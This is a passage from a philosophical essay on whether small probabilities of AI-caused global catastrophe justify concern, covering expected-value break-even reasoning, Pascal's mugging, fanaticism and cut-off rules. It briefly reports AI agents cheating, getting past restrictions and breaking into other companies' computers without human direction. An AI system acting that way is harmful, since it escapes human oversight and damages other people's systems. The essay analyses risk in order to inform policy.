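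## The argument that a small probability is enough to justify concern

Suppose a reader has weighed these estimates and can say only that the chance of a global catastrophe from AI this century is somewhere between 0.01% and 5%. According to the low-bar argument, she doesn't need a better number before she takes the danger seriously, because even 0.01% is too high for a disaster of that size. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

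1. AI has at least a small probability of causing a very large harm.
2. The larger a harm is, the less probable it needs to be before it deserves attention.
3. The probability of this harm is high enough for its size.
4. People can do something that reduces the risk by enough to be worth the cost.

Defenders of the argument have mostly argued for its first three premises. The premise that people can do something worthwhile gets much less attention, although most practical disagreements depend on it.

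### Price, *Challenger* and the airlines

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the principle that the larger a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify concern. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. He says the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with as much certainty as the stakes require, though he doesn't claim they were wrong about it.

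People already follow the principle when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

His main historical case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had damaged the O-rings, rubber-like seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had foreseen the problem six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management later said it had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic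 failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

The *Challenger* disaster shows the danger of ignoring experts, but it is a weaker illustration of the claim that a small probability is enough to justify concern. Thiokol's engineers thought the launch was too dangerous. They weren't arguing that a disaster was very unlikely but too awful to risk. The precaution they wanted was also easy to take, since NASA only had to wait for warmer weather. Price himself points out that the engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas AI scientists were warning about systems that did not yet exist, and leading figures in the field disagreed with one another.

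Price uses commercial aviation as a standard of safety. It has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could kill everyone.

A 1-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. Each person's risk is about the same as that of taking one flight. But passengers accept that risk because they want to get somewhere, and the figure for AI doesn't account for what people would gain. It also lacks a time period, which matters because one in ten million per year is a much stricter limit than one in ten million per flight for someone who flies every week.

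Price moves quickly from the level of risk that is *acceptable* to the level that deserves to be *taken seriously*, but these can be very different. A town might take a one-in-a-million risk of a dam collapse seriously enough to commission an inspection, then sensibly accept the risk after learning that a new dam would cost more than the town is worth.

### Chappell's 1%

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues for the premises about probability in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He says that nothing in principle stops people from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away. He infers that a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that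 even slower progress could gradually cause humans to lose control of events. Chappell concludes that a 1% chance of developing such a technology within a decade justifies urgent research and precautions.

The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, though it is easy to misread as the chance of extinction. To get the overall risk, a reader has to multiply it by the chance of disaster if the technology does arrive. "We can't be confident humanity would survive" could describe a 10% chance of disaster or a one-in-a-thousand chance. The first makes the overall risk 0.1%, or eight million expected deaths, and the second makes it 0.001%, or 80,000 expected deaths.

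One commenter on Chappell's essay thought 1% was far too high because language models were not a step towards superintelligence. Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when progress has already been extraordinary and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. Now that AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, a figure far below 1% is hard to defend.

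The same reader had a better objection, which was that even if the chance were 1%, companies, universities and governments already work on AI safety, and nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell answered that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. The objection is too strong, since researchers can study how today's agents cheat or get past restrictions. But it exposes a gap in the argument from small probabilities, because spending money on a danger that nobody could reduce would achieve nothing, even though the danger might still be worth worrying about.

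### What changes when the harm is smaller than extinction

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He explains that he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up the institute after receiving a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announcing that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety.

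Reducing the risk by 0.1% would save an expected 8.3 million lives if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point, since 0.001 × 8.3 billion is 8.3 million. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 5%, the expected saving is about 415,000 lives. The first reading also requires an initial risk of at least 0.1%, since a smaller risk can't fall by a tenth of a percentage point. Gowers doesn't claim that mathematicians can achieve such a reduction. He notes that Tsimerman himself expects that a treaty to slow AI development would do far more, especially in the short term.

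Gowers and Price are both writing about the death of everyone. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, each percentage point of risk represents a tenth as many deaths, so the probability needed to justify the same effort is ten times as high. But forecasters also think such disasters are more likely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction a 3% chance by 2100 and any global catastrophe 12%. If the difference is the chance of a catastrophe with survivors, and each one kills the minimum of 800 million, the expected deaths are

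$$0.03 \times 8 \text{ billion} = 240 \text{ million} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.09 \times 800 \text{ million} = 72 \text{ million}$$

The superforecasters' medians give about 30 million and 14 million. Subtracting medians is only approximate, but smaller catastrophes clearly make up a substantial part of the total. The argument is therefore much weaker for someone who thinks extinction is impossible, but it still has considerable force.

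Extinction matters much more if one also counts everybody who would otherwise have been born. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, describes risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. For extinction, the exposure could include all human life until the sun burns out. Benthall complains that people who warn of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" rarely specify the other outcomes or the hazard. He thinks more mundane losses are far likelier.

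The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio offers one way to answer him in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Bengio thinks the case for attention does not need infinite stakes, because AI could also cause "non-infinite but unacceptable losses", such as the loss of democracy. Restricting the argument to people now alive makes the stakes smaller but avoids the dispute over how much future generations count.

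People can also learn from a smaller harm and prevent the next one. After an accident that kills 50 patients, hospitals can change their software before it happens again. This reduces the value of acting in advance, though it doesn't help the patients who died. Nobody can learn from extinction, and people might be unable to end an entrenched dictatorship even if they understood how it came about.

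### The break-even rule

A simple rule brings together the size of a harm, its probability and the cost of doing something about it. A measure is worth taking if

$$\Delta p \times H > C$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the amount by which the measure reduces the probability of the harm, $H$ is the size of the harm, and $C$ is everything people give up for the measure, in the same units as $H$. Dividing both sides by $H$ gives

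$$\Delta p > \frac{C}{H}$$

This is an exact version of Price's principle. If the harm is twice as large, a measure with the same cost needs to reduce its probability by only half as much.

Take a global catastrophe that kills 800 million people and has a probability of 0.01%. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk reduces the probability by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, and saves

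$$0.00001 \times 800{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}000$$

expected lives. For an event that kills 50, the same reduction saves 0.0005 expected lives. If a government is willing to spend $1 million to save a life, it should pay up to $8 billion for the measure in the first case and $500 in the second.

The table shows how much a $1 billion measure would have to reduce the probability of a single event to break even.

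| Deaths if the event happens | Smallest worthwhile reduction in its probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | No reduction is enough |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 800 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 million |

Preventing a 50-death accident that was certain to happen would be worth only $50 million, so the government would have to prevent more than 20 such accidents to justify spending $1 billion. But the table includes only deaths. If the accident would also do $100 billion in damage, reducing its probability by about one percentage point would be enough.

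Under this rule, a "non-zero" risk is not enough by itself to justify concern. The undated essay *Simple argument that AI poses danger* argues that AI will probably change every aspect of life very fast, that such change is hard to steer, and that the result could be extremely bad for people. It dismisses talk of exact probabilities as distracting. This reasoning shows that disaster is possible, but the chance could still be one in a trillion. At those odds, eliminating the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people would save 0.0008 expected lives, and hardly any measure would be worth its cost.

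Even a reliable probability would give only an upper limit on what a measure could achieve. If the risk is 0.01%, removing all of it saves 80,000 expected lives, but a particular law might remove half of it, none of it, or make matters worse. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argued that the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity may be low partly because people would try to deflect it, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the low number that they don't need to try. For AI, it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean, since companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of building products.

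### Four meanings of "concern"

People who conclude that a risk "justifies concern" may mean that society should discuss it, study it, take easy precautions or accept burdensome restrictions. The evidence they need depends on which of these they mean.

**Discussion** requires little except attention, so even a very small probability can justify it. This is most of what Price asks for. Chappell, too, addresses people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all, and leaves the form of the response open. Some critics say the subject distracts from present harms. Price answers that regulators have to deal with both, and that early decisions about a technology limit later ones. Bengio observes that people rarely ask others to stop talking about climate change for fear of distracting from child labour. Attention is limited, so the critics have reason to question how much time the subject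 gets, but their objection doesn't justify ignoring it.

**Study** passes the test almost as easily. If a life is valued at $1 million, a $100 million research programme would break even if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by one in eight million. The research can reduce that probability only if its findings change what someone does. The Large Hadron Collider is an encouraging precedent, because critics' fears about black holes led physicists to replace a weak safety case with a much stronger one, without abandoning the collider.

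Advocates of a precaution with few downsides still need a specific argument for how it would prevent the harm and why its benefits would exceed its downsides. Some measures don't need this argument because they are useful for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help on balance "even if the risk is negligible", and governments can justify those policies without first settling the probability of catastrophe.

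**Restrictions that do serious harm** need far more than a small probability of catastrophe to justify them. The LEAP panel's median expert expected 1.15 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Suppose a restriction caused that many deaths by delaying medical progress. If the chance of an 800-million-death catastrophe were 0.01%, even a restriction that removed the whole risk would save only 80,000 expected lives. If the chance were 5%, a restriction that removed a tenth of the risk would save four million expected lives and be worth it.

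A 1% risk of a catastrophe short of extinction therefore justifies halting AI development only if a halt would remove enough of that risk. In this example, cutting a 1% risk by a tenth would save 800,000 expected lives, fewer than the restriction would lose. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are warning against trusting the 1% estimate, are too quick to write that even a risk this small would have drastic policy implications, including a possible halt.

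Bengio favours doing more than studying the risk. If AI could double life expectancy but might also kill everyone or end democracy, he would slow its development and accept a later cure for cancer. That can be the right choice if the probability is 5%, the median answer he cites from a survey of AI researchers, and still be the wrong one if it is 0.01%.

Price and Bengio both use the higher numbers to answer the objection, related to Pascal's wager, that their reasoning would let a minute probability justify anything. They reply that the probabilities people actually give are not minute. Some are very high; the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The reply is fair, but it changes the low-bar argument, which was attractive because it seemed not to require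 defending a particular number. Someone who relies on 5% or 50% has to defend that number, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can.

### Cowen and the "safe uncertainty fallacy"

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that anyone can give useful odds. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he points out that nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thinks that people who keep arguing about the future become pessimistic because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how it might survive. He advises going ahead with AI, or as he puts it, to "take the plunge".

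Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would know what was going to happen, and nobody would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. Alexander considers three ways to rescue Cowen's inference:

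- *Nothing has killed humanity before, so the starting probability should be very low.* Alexander says this depends on the reference class. Instead of past inventions, he could count about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species succeeded its human ancestors and wiped them out.
- *There are a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one, so it has a 1% chance.* The outcomes need not be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more of them.
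- *Nobody has proved the danger, so its probability is zero.* Early in 2020, Alexander recalls, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. There was no evidence that it couldn't, either.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make anyone safe, but his rule for ignorance is less convincing. He says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. If that person applies the rule to "AI will cause extinction", "AI will bring an age of plenty" and "AI will change very little", the probabilities add up to 150%, although at most one of the statements can be true. Ignorance alone can't support a high estimate any more than a low one. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI himself. He gives extinction a 33% chance and says he reached that figure by thinking about the question at length.

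Cowen's case against slowing AI down also includes arguments that don't depend on the fallacy. He supports work on aligning AI with human intentions and has funded some of it, so he already accepts discussion, study and at least some precautions with few drawbacks. But he argues that the calm of recent decades, with American dominance and little radical technological change, is ending anyway, so people can't choose to preserve it. If the United States held back, he thinks, China would take the lead, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. He also argues that AI might help with other existential risks. In terms of the break-even rule, he expects restrictions to have large drawbacks and to reduce the risk by little or nothing.

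Cowen's view has changed little since. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) describes him as thinking that worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. In March 2026 he argued in The Free Press that America's enemies would not slow AI down even if the American government did. That summer he answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop AI or significantly slow it down.

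These objections to a restriction are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of AI, Cowen can't be confident that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, as he says it will, or that restraint would achieve nothing. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* adds that some people did predict the recent AI progress he had called unpredictable. The response agrees that society is going ahead with AI, and says society should work on keeping control of the technology.

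Cowen has since challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that most of the investment advice he has received from them was optimistic, and that some of it, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, paid off well. That is evidence that they understood how fast AI would grow, but it is much weaker evidence that they can predict a catastrophe, and few investors could profit from that prediction.

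### Who has to prove what

Price thinks the burden of proof falls more heavily on people who dismiss the risk. If they are wrong, the harm could be enormous, so he sets an "exceedingly high" standard for putting the concern aside, even for experts. Bengio also wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about, and says most arguments he hears fall far short of that.

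In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say that people who use high estimates of extinction risk to call for such limits must therefore justify those estimates and answer the suspicion that they are too high. They would demand the same scrutiny of low estimates if anybody used those to argue for restrictions.

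The two positions are more compatible than they look, because they concern different decisions. A person can hold that nobody has shown AI to be either safe enough to ignore or dangerous enough to ban. Similarly, a doctor should order tests for a patient who might be having a heart attack, but needs much better evidence before operating. Bengio comes close to this view when he says that surveys of experts are an important signal but not enough on their own to drive policy.

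They do conflict when waiting for proof is itself dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, and Bengio notes that laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place. People exposed to the risk could also apply the liberal principle to companies. They could argue that a company releasing a system that might kill them is acting on its own controversial belief that the system is safe, without their consent. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state has special obligations because, unlike a software company, it can use force, but a government that declines to act is still deciding who bears the risk.

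## Objections from extremely small probabilities

Hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero, so if a nonzero chance of catastrophe were enough to justify concern about AI, as people sometimes suggest, we would also have to guard against every other disaster anyone could imagine. Price accepts this as a reasonable worry about his own principle, since NASA could fairly have asked the *Challenger* engineers whether they would ever let the shuttle launch.

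### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person who is unsure whether God exists should live as a believer, because a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and gives up only some finite pleasures if not. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite, so it makes no difference how unlikely God's existence is.

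An old reply to Pascal's wager is that there might be a god who rewards doubters and punishes believers. That possibility also has a non-zero probability and an infinite payoff, so the calculation no longer favours belief. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, pointed out that this reply works less well when the payoff is finite. In his *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginably large number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. Perhaps paying him is about as likely to cause the deaths as refusing. But unless the two probabilities are exactly equal, the tiny difference between them, multiplied by so many lives, outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky feared that such differences would determine the actions of an AI that calculated expected values strictly.

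The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), rewrote the story as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal sees perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money. He thinks a return of 2,000 times is much less likely, because he doubts the mugger has that much, so he can still refuse.

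The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal gives a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the man has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain, in happy days, is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ quadrillion}}{10 \text{ quadrillion}} - 1 = 99$$

and he hands over the wallet. His mistake may be that he gives the same credence to every promise, whatever its size. If his credence fell tenfold each time the promise grew tenfold, a bigger promise would never improve the deal. But it isn't obvious that a reasonable person's credence has to fall that fast.

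Sceptics also compare AI risk to alien invasion. An invasion could kill everyone and nobody can prove that it won't happen, yet no government keeps a fleet ready to fight one. In the comments on Chappell's *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, one reader noted that many clever people have spent a lot of time on UFOs too, and that over a billion people believe in Hinduism. Another replied that supernatural claims conflict with science, whereas human-level AI is possible in principle and companies are spending enormous sums to build it. That reply is fair about the supernatural, but it doesn't address alien invasion, which would break no law of physics.

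### When the precaution might also cause a catastrophe

The philosopher Neil Manson argues that a precautionary rule defeats itself if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger it. Someone might use the rule "if an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe, stop it" to call for a ban on advanced AI. But the ban could possibly cause a catastrophe too. Countries might go to war to enforce it, or a plague might kill hundreds of millions of people whom an AI-designed vaccine would have saved. These outcomes need only be possible, not likely, for the rule to apply, so it forbids both the AI and the ban. Pascal's wager faces a similar problem, because a god who punishes believers is also possible.

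A rule that compares probabilities can escape this objection. If a ban is less likely to end in catastrophe than continued development, the rule favours the ban. But someone has to estimate both probabilities, which the appeal to mere possibility was supposed to avoid. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, gives AI as an example of how hard this can be, because slowing research might help prevent extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives.

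Stewart also proves that one precise version of the comparative rule conflicts with a very modest principle of choice. This version requires people to reject whichever of two options is more likely to be catastrophic, and forbids them to reject either if the chances are equal. For example, two policies might each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe and differ only in that one is less likely to cause a recession. That policy is plainly better, but the rule doesn't allow anyone to reject the other. Stewart acknowledges that a defender of the rule could drop the part about ties. Even then, a one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of catastrophe would override every other difference between two policies.

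### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of choice has an awkward consequence, so no theory can refuse the mugger and be sensible about everything else.

They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and he goes on like this, multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999 each time. Every swap looks like a bargain. After 50,000 of them the ticket promises $10^{50{,}000}$ years, with a probability of

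$$0.999^{50{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-22}$$

and its owner almost certainly dies that night. A theory can respond in three ways:

- A *reckless* theory recommends every swap, and so gives up a certain good, however large, for a minute chance of a vastly larger one.
- A *timid* theory rejects some swap, even though the loss of probability is tiny and the possible gain has no limit.
- An *intransitive* theory ranks each ticket above the one before it but doesn't rank the last above the first.

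The same problem arises for precautions, which aim to avoid harms rather than secure gains. Someone who is reckless about harms would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a long enough period of suffering.

The usual way to be timid is to limit how much value there can be, so that beyond some point extra years add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible for harms, because another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad when many came before it. A limit also makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts. If the universe were already near its maximum value because of wonderful events in distant galaxies long ago, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would hardly matter.

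In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people managed without decision theory for most of history and can put it aside, without being irrational, when it gives absurd results. This is sensible advice for Pascal's mugging, but it is less useful for a danger like AI, where people disagree about whether the result is absurd.

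### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, chooses recklessness, which he calls *fanaticism*. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second studies whether minds could run on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and the donation has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson concludes that the second donation is better, however small the chance. He admits that he finds this counterintuitive when the chance is 1 in $10^{100}$, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when it had a one-in-a-million chance.

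Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has even stranger consequences. In one of his cases, a woman thinks a modest certain good is at least as good as a tiny chance of any finite good, however large. She judges options by the total value of the world's whole history, and she is very uncertain how well life went in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. That uncertainty affects both options equally, so it ought to make no difference to her choice.

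But if the uncertainty is wide enough, it can reverse her ranking. The safe option's modest good barely changes the chance that the world's total reaches any particular level. The risky option adds a small chance of an enormous total, which can make it at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level, and more likely to reach some. An option like that is better by almost anyone's standards, so she has to choose it. Yet she knows that if she studied the Indus Valley until she had no doubts left, she would again think the risky option no better, whatever she discovered. It seems irrational to hold a preference that she knows she would abandon after learning more.

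The argument shows that rejecting fanaticism has an unwelcome consequence, but only under some unusual conditions. The uncertainty about the past must have a particular shape, with extremely heavy tails, and Wilkinson accepts that a person may know enough history to rule this out. He also assumes that value adds up without limit across all of space and time. Someone who judges a policy only by its effects on people doesn't need to consider what happened in the Indus Valley.

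### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The opposite proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000. He chose this figure because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that sensible people don't worry about. Condorcet proposed one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people should ignore very small probabilities however much is at stake. His suggested cut-off is one in two quadrillion, according to the philosopher Petra Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, though he thinks people can reasonably choose different ones.

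Monton argues partly from the fact that we only live once. Gamblers who maximise expected value do well if they can repeat their bets often enough, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-quadrillion bet until it pays. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, so unlikely bets can pay off collectively. His reply fits charitable donations better than a global catastrophe, because humanity can't go through many global catastrophes and average out the results.

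A more serious problem is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely it is described. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number and pays the player that many dollars. Anyone should want to play, but each result has a probability below the cut-off, so a player who ignored them all would see nothing to gain. Pruss responds by amending the rule rather than abandoning it.

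The same trick works on the risk from AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe in the next ten years, and that the risk is the same every day. That is 100 times Buffon's cut-off. But ten years contain about 3,650 days, and the chance of a catastrophe on any one of them is

$$\frac{0.01}{3{,}650} = \frac{1}{365{,}000}$$

which is below both Buffon's cut-off and Condorcet's. An official who considered the danger afresh each morning would ignore it every day for ten years, and the country would still run the full 1% risk. To get below Monton's cut-off she would have to divide the decade into periods of about 16 microseconds. Nobody would do that, but nothing in the rule forbids it.

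The essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries an eight-in-a-million risk of injury, well below Buffon's cut-off. But someone who did it every day for 50 years would have about a 14% chance of being hurt. The natural solution is to apply the cut-off to the whole habit rather than to each crossing. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats seatbelts this way. A driver who buckles up for one long trip is following a general policy that guards against a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100. For AI, this means looking at the risk over decades rather than day by day.

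Precautions can also be divided into many small parts. Kosonen describes an asteroid heading for the Earth. Many defence systems could fire at it, each with a tiny chance of hitting it, and together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores her own tiny chance, nobody fires. A government that dismissed each AI safeguard because it reduced the probability of catastrophe by less than one in 10,000 could likewise end up with no safeguards.

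Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful rule, *tail discounting*, under which people ignore only the very best and very worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. Dividing an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't change what this rule recommends. But Kosonen notes that someone who follows it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

### What changes when the stakes are finite

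Most of these puzzles need payoffs that can grow without limit, but there is a limit to how much harm can come to people now alive. Suppose the devil starts by offering to save one life for certain and multiplies the number by ten at each swap. After nine swaps, he is offering a 99.1% chance of saving a billion lives, and a person could accept all nine without being reckless. For a tenth swap, he would have to offer to save ten billion people, which is more than exist.

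The break-even rule therefore already protects against muggers when the stakes are limited. If a government values a life at $1 million, a catastrophe that kills 800 million people is a loss of $800 trillion. Removing a one-in-two-quadrillion chance of it would be worth 40 cents, so Monton's cut-off makes almost no difference. Removing a one-in-10,000 chance would be worth $80 billion, so a government that adopted Buffon's cut-off would ignore dangers worth spending a great deal to prevent.

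A permanent worldwide dictatorship is an exception because it could harm everyone born under it, which makes the stakes enormous for anyone who gives future generations full weight. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger with no magic asks a stranger in a pub to buy him a pint, relying on plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. Counting only people alive today avoids this problem.

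Published estimates of AI risk are also far above the proposed cut-offs. The LEAP panel's median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at 1% even if AI progress is slow, which is 100 times Buffon's figure. The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, or 12 times Buffon's figure. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that comparisons with Pascal are inappropriate for any risk of one in a million or more, and both estimates are at least 1,000 times that.

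Critics reply that these estimates are themselves in dispute. The reader who brought up UFOs in reply to Chappell gave the example of one person who puts the chance of human-level AI within ten years at 2% and another who puts it at 0.002%. The lower figure is one in 50,000, which is below Buffon's cut-off but above Condorcet's. A cut-off can't settle this kind of dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the risk is above it. But a critic who compares AI catastrophe to the mugger's promise also has to defend an extremely low probability, which is hard to do given Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments.

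### Possibilities with and without evidence

The mugger's offer is suspicious because Pascal had no evidence for the probability he named, not because that probability was small. If a known defect gives each of 100 million cars a one-in-a-million chance of catching fire this year, about 100 of them will burn, and the manufacturer should recall them. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes chances within a known model, such as the 1-in-38 chance of a particular number at roulette, from a person's credences about which model of the world is correct. The fire risk is the first kind of probability, and Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is the second. He named that figure only because the mugger kept pressing him, and he had no evidence that it was better than one in $10^{30}$.

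A *bare possibility* is something people can describe without contradiction but have no evidence for. Its opposite is usually just as easy to describe. For example, a mugger might kill unless he is paid, or he might kill only if he is paid. Manson's objection works so well against rules based on bare possibility because nobody can tell which action is the precaution. Evidence can resolve this by making one possibility more credible than its opposite.

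This suggests that a danger should count only if someone can explain how an activity would cause the harm and some observation supports that explanation. An alien invasion is physically possible, but it doesn't meet these conditions because nobody has detected aliens or knows whether sending signals into space would make an attack more or less likely.

A danger can meet the standard before it causes harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. But companies had been selling CFCs since the 1930s, and for four decades the danger would have failed the standard because nobody knew the mechanism. So the lack of a danger that meets the standard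 is weak evidence that a new technology is safe, particularly if few people have looked for one.

Several AI dangers meet the standard at least in part. AI agents have already broken into other companies' computers without human direction, so a damaging cyberattack by an AI system is much more than a bare possibility. The evidence for the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic is more mixed. Biologists understand how a virus could spread and kill millions, but written tests and laboratory trials give conflicting results on how much AI would help an attacker.

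A permanent dictatorship is harder to judge. Governments already use AI for surveillance, which is evidence that the early steps could happen, but no regime has shown that it could last forever. People applying the standard honestly could disagree about whether evidence for the early steps is enough.

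## Choosing between policies when the probability is unknown

There can be good evidence for a danger but no defensible estimate of its probability. Governments still have to decide what to permit, and delay usually means permitting whatever companies are already doing. Decision theorists have devised rules for this situation, some of which need only a list of possible outcomes, while others need a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

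### Knight, Keynes and Ellsberg's urn

Frank Knight argued in 1921 that uncertainty differs in kind from measurable risk. John Maynard Keynes took much the same view in the 1930s. The spin of a roulette wheel was not uncertain in his sense, and the weather was only moderately so, but he wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years.

Keynes noticed that people who have to act despite their ignorance tend to hide it from themselves. They assume that the future will resemble the present, that market prices already reflect what is coming, or that the majority knows better than they do. He thought these assumptions were liable to fail when people know very little about the future. Someone who expects AI to be harmless because earlier technologies did not end in catastrophe is relying on the first assumption.

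The statistician Leonard Savage offered the main alternative in 1954. He proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, she acts as if she had given every event a probability and was maximising an expected value. On this view, people can treat all uncertainty as risk.

Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, challenged this view with an imaginary urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if she bet correctly on its color.

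| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred A to B, and D to C. Preferring A to B suggests they thought red more likely than black. But C and D both win on yellow, so preferring D to C suggests they thought black more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes many people as acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply.

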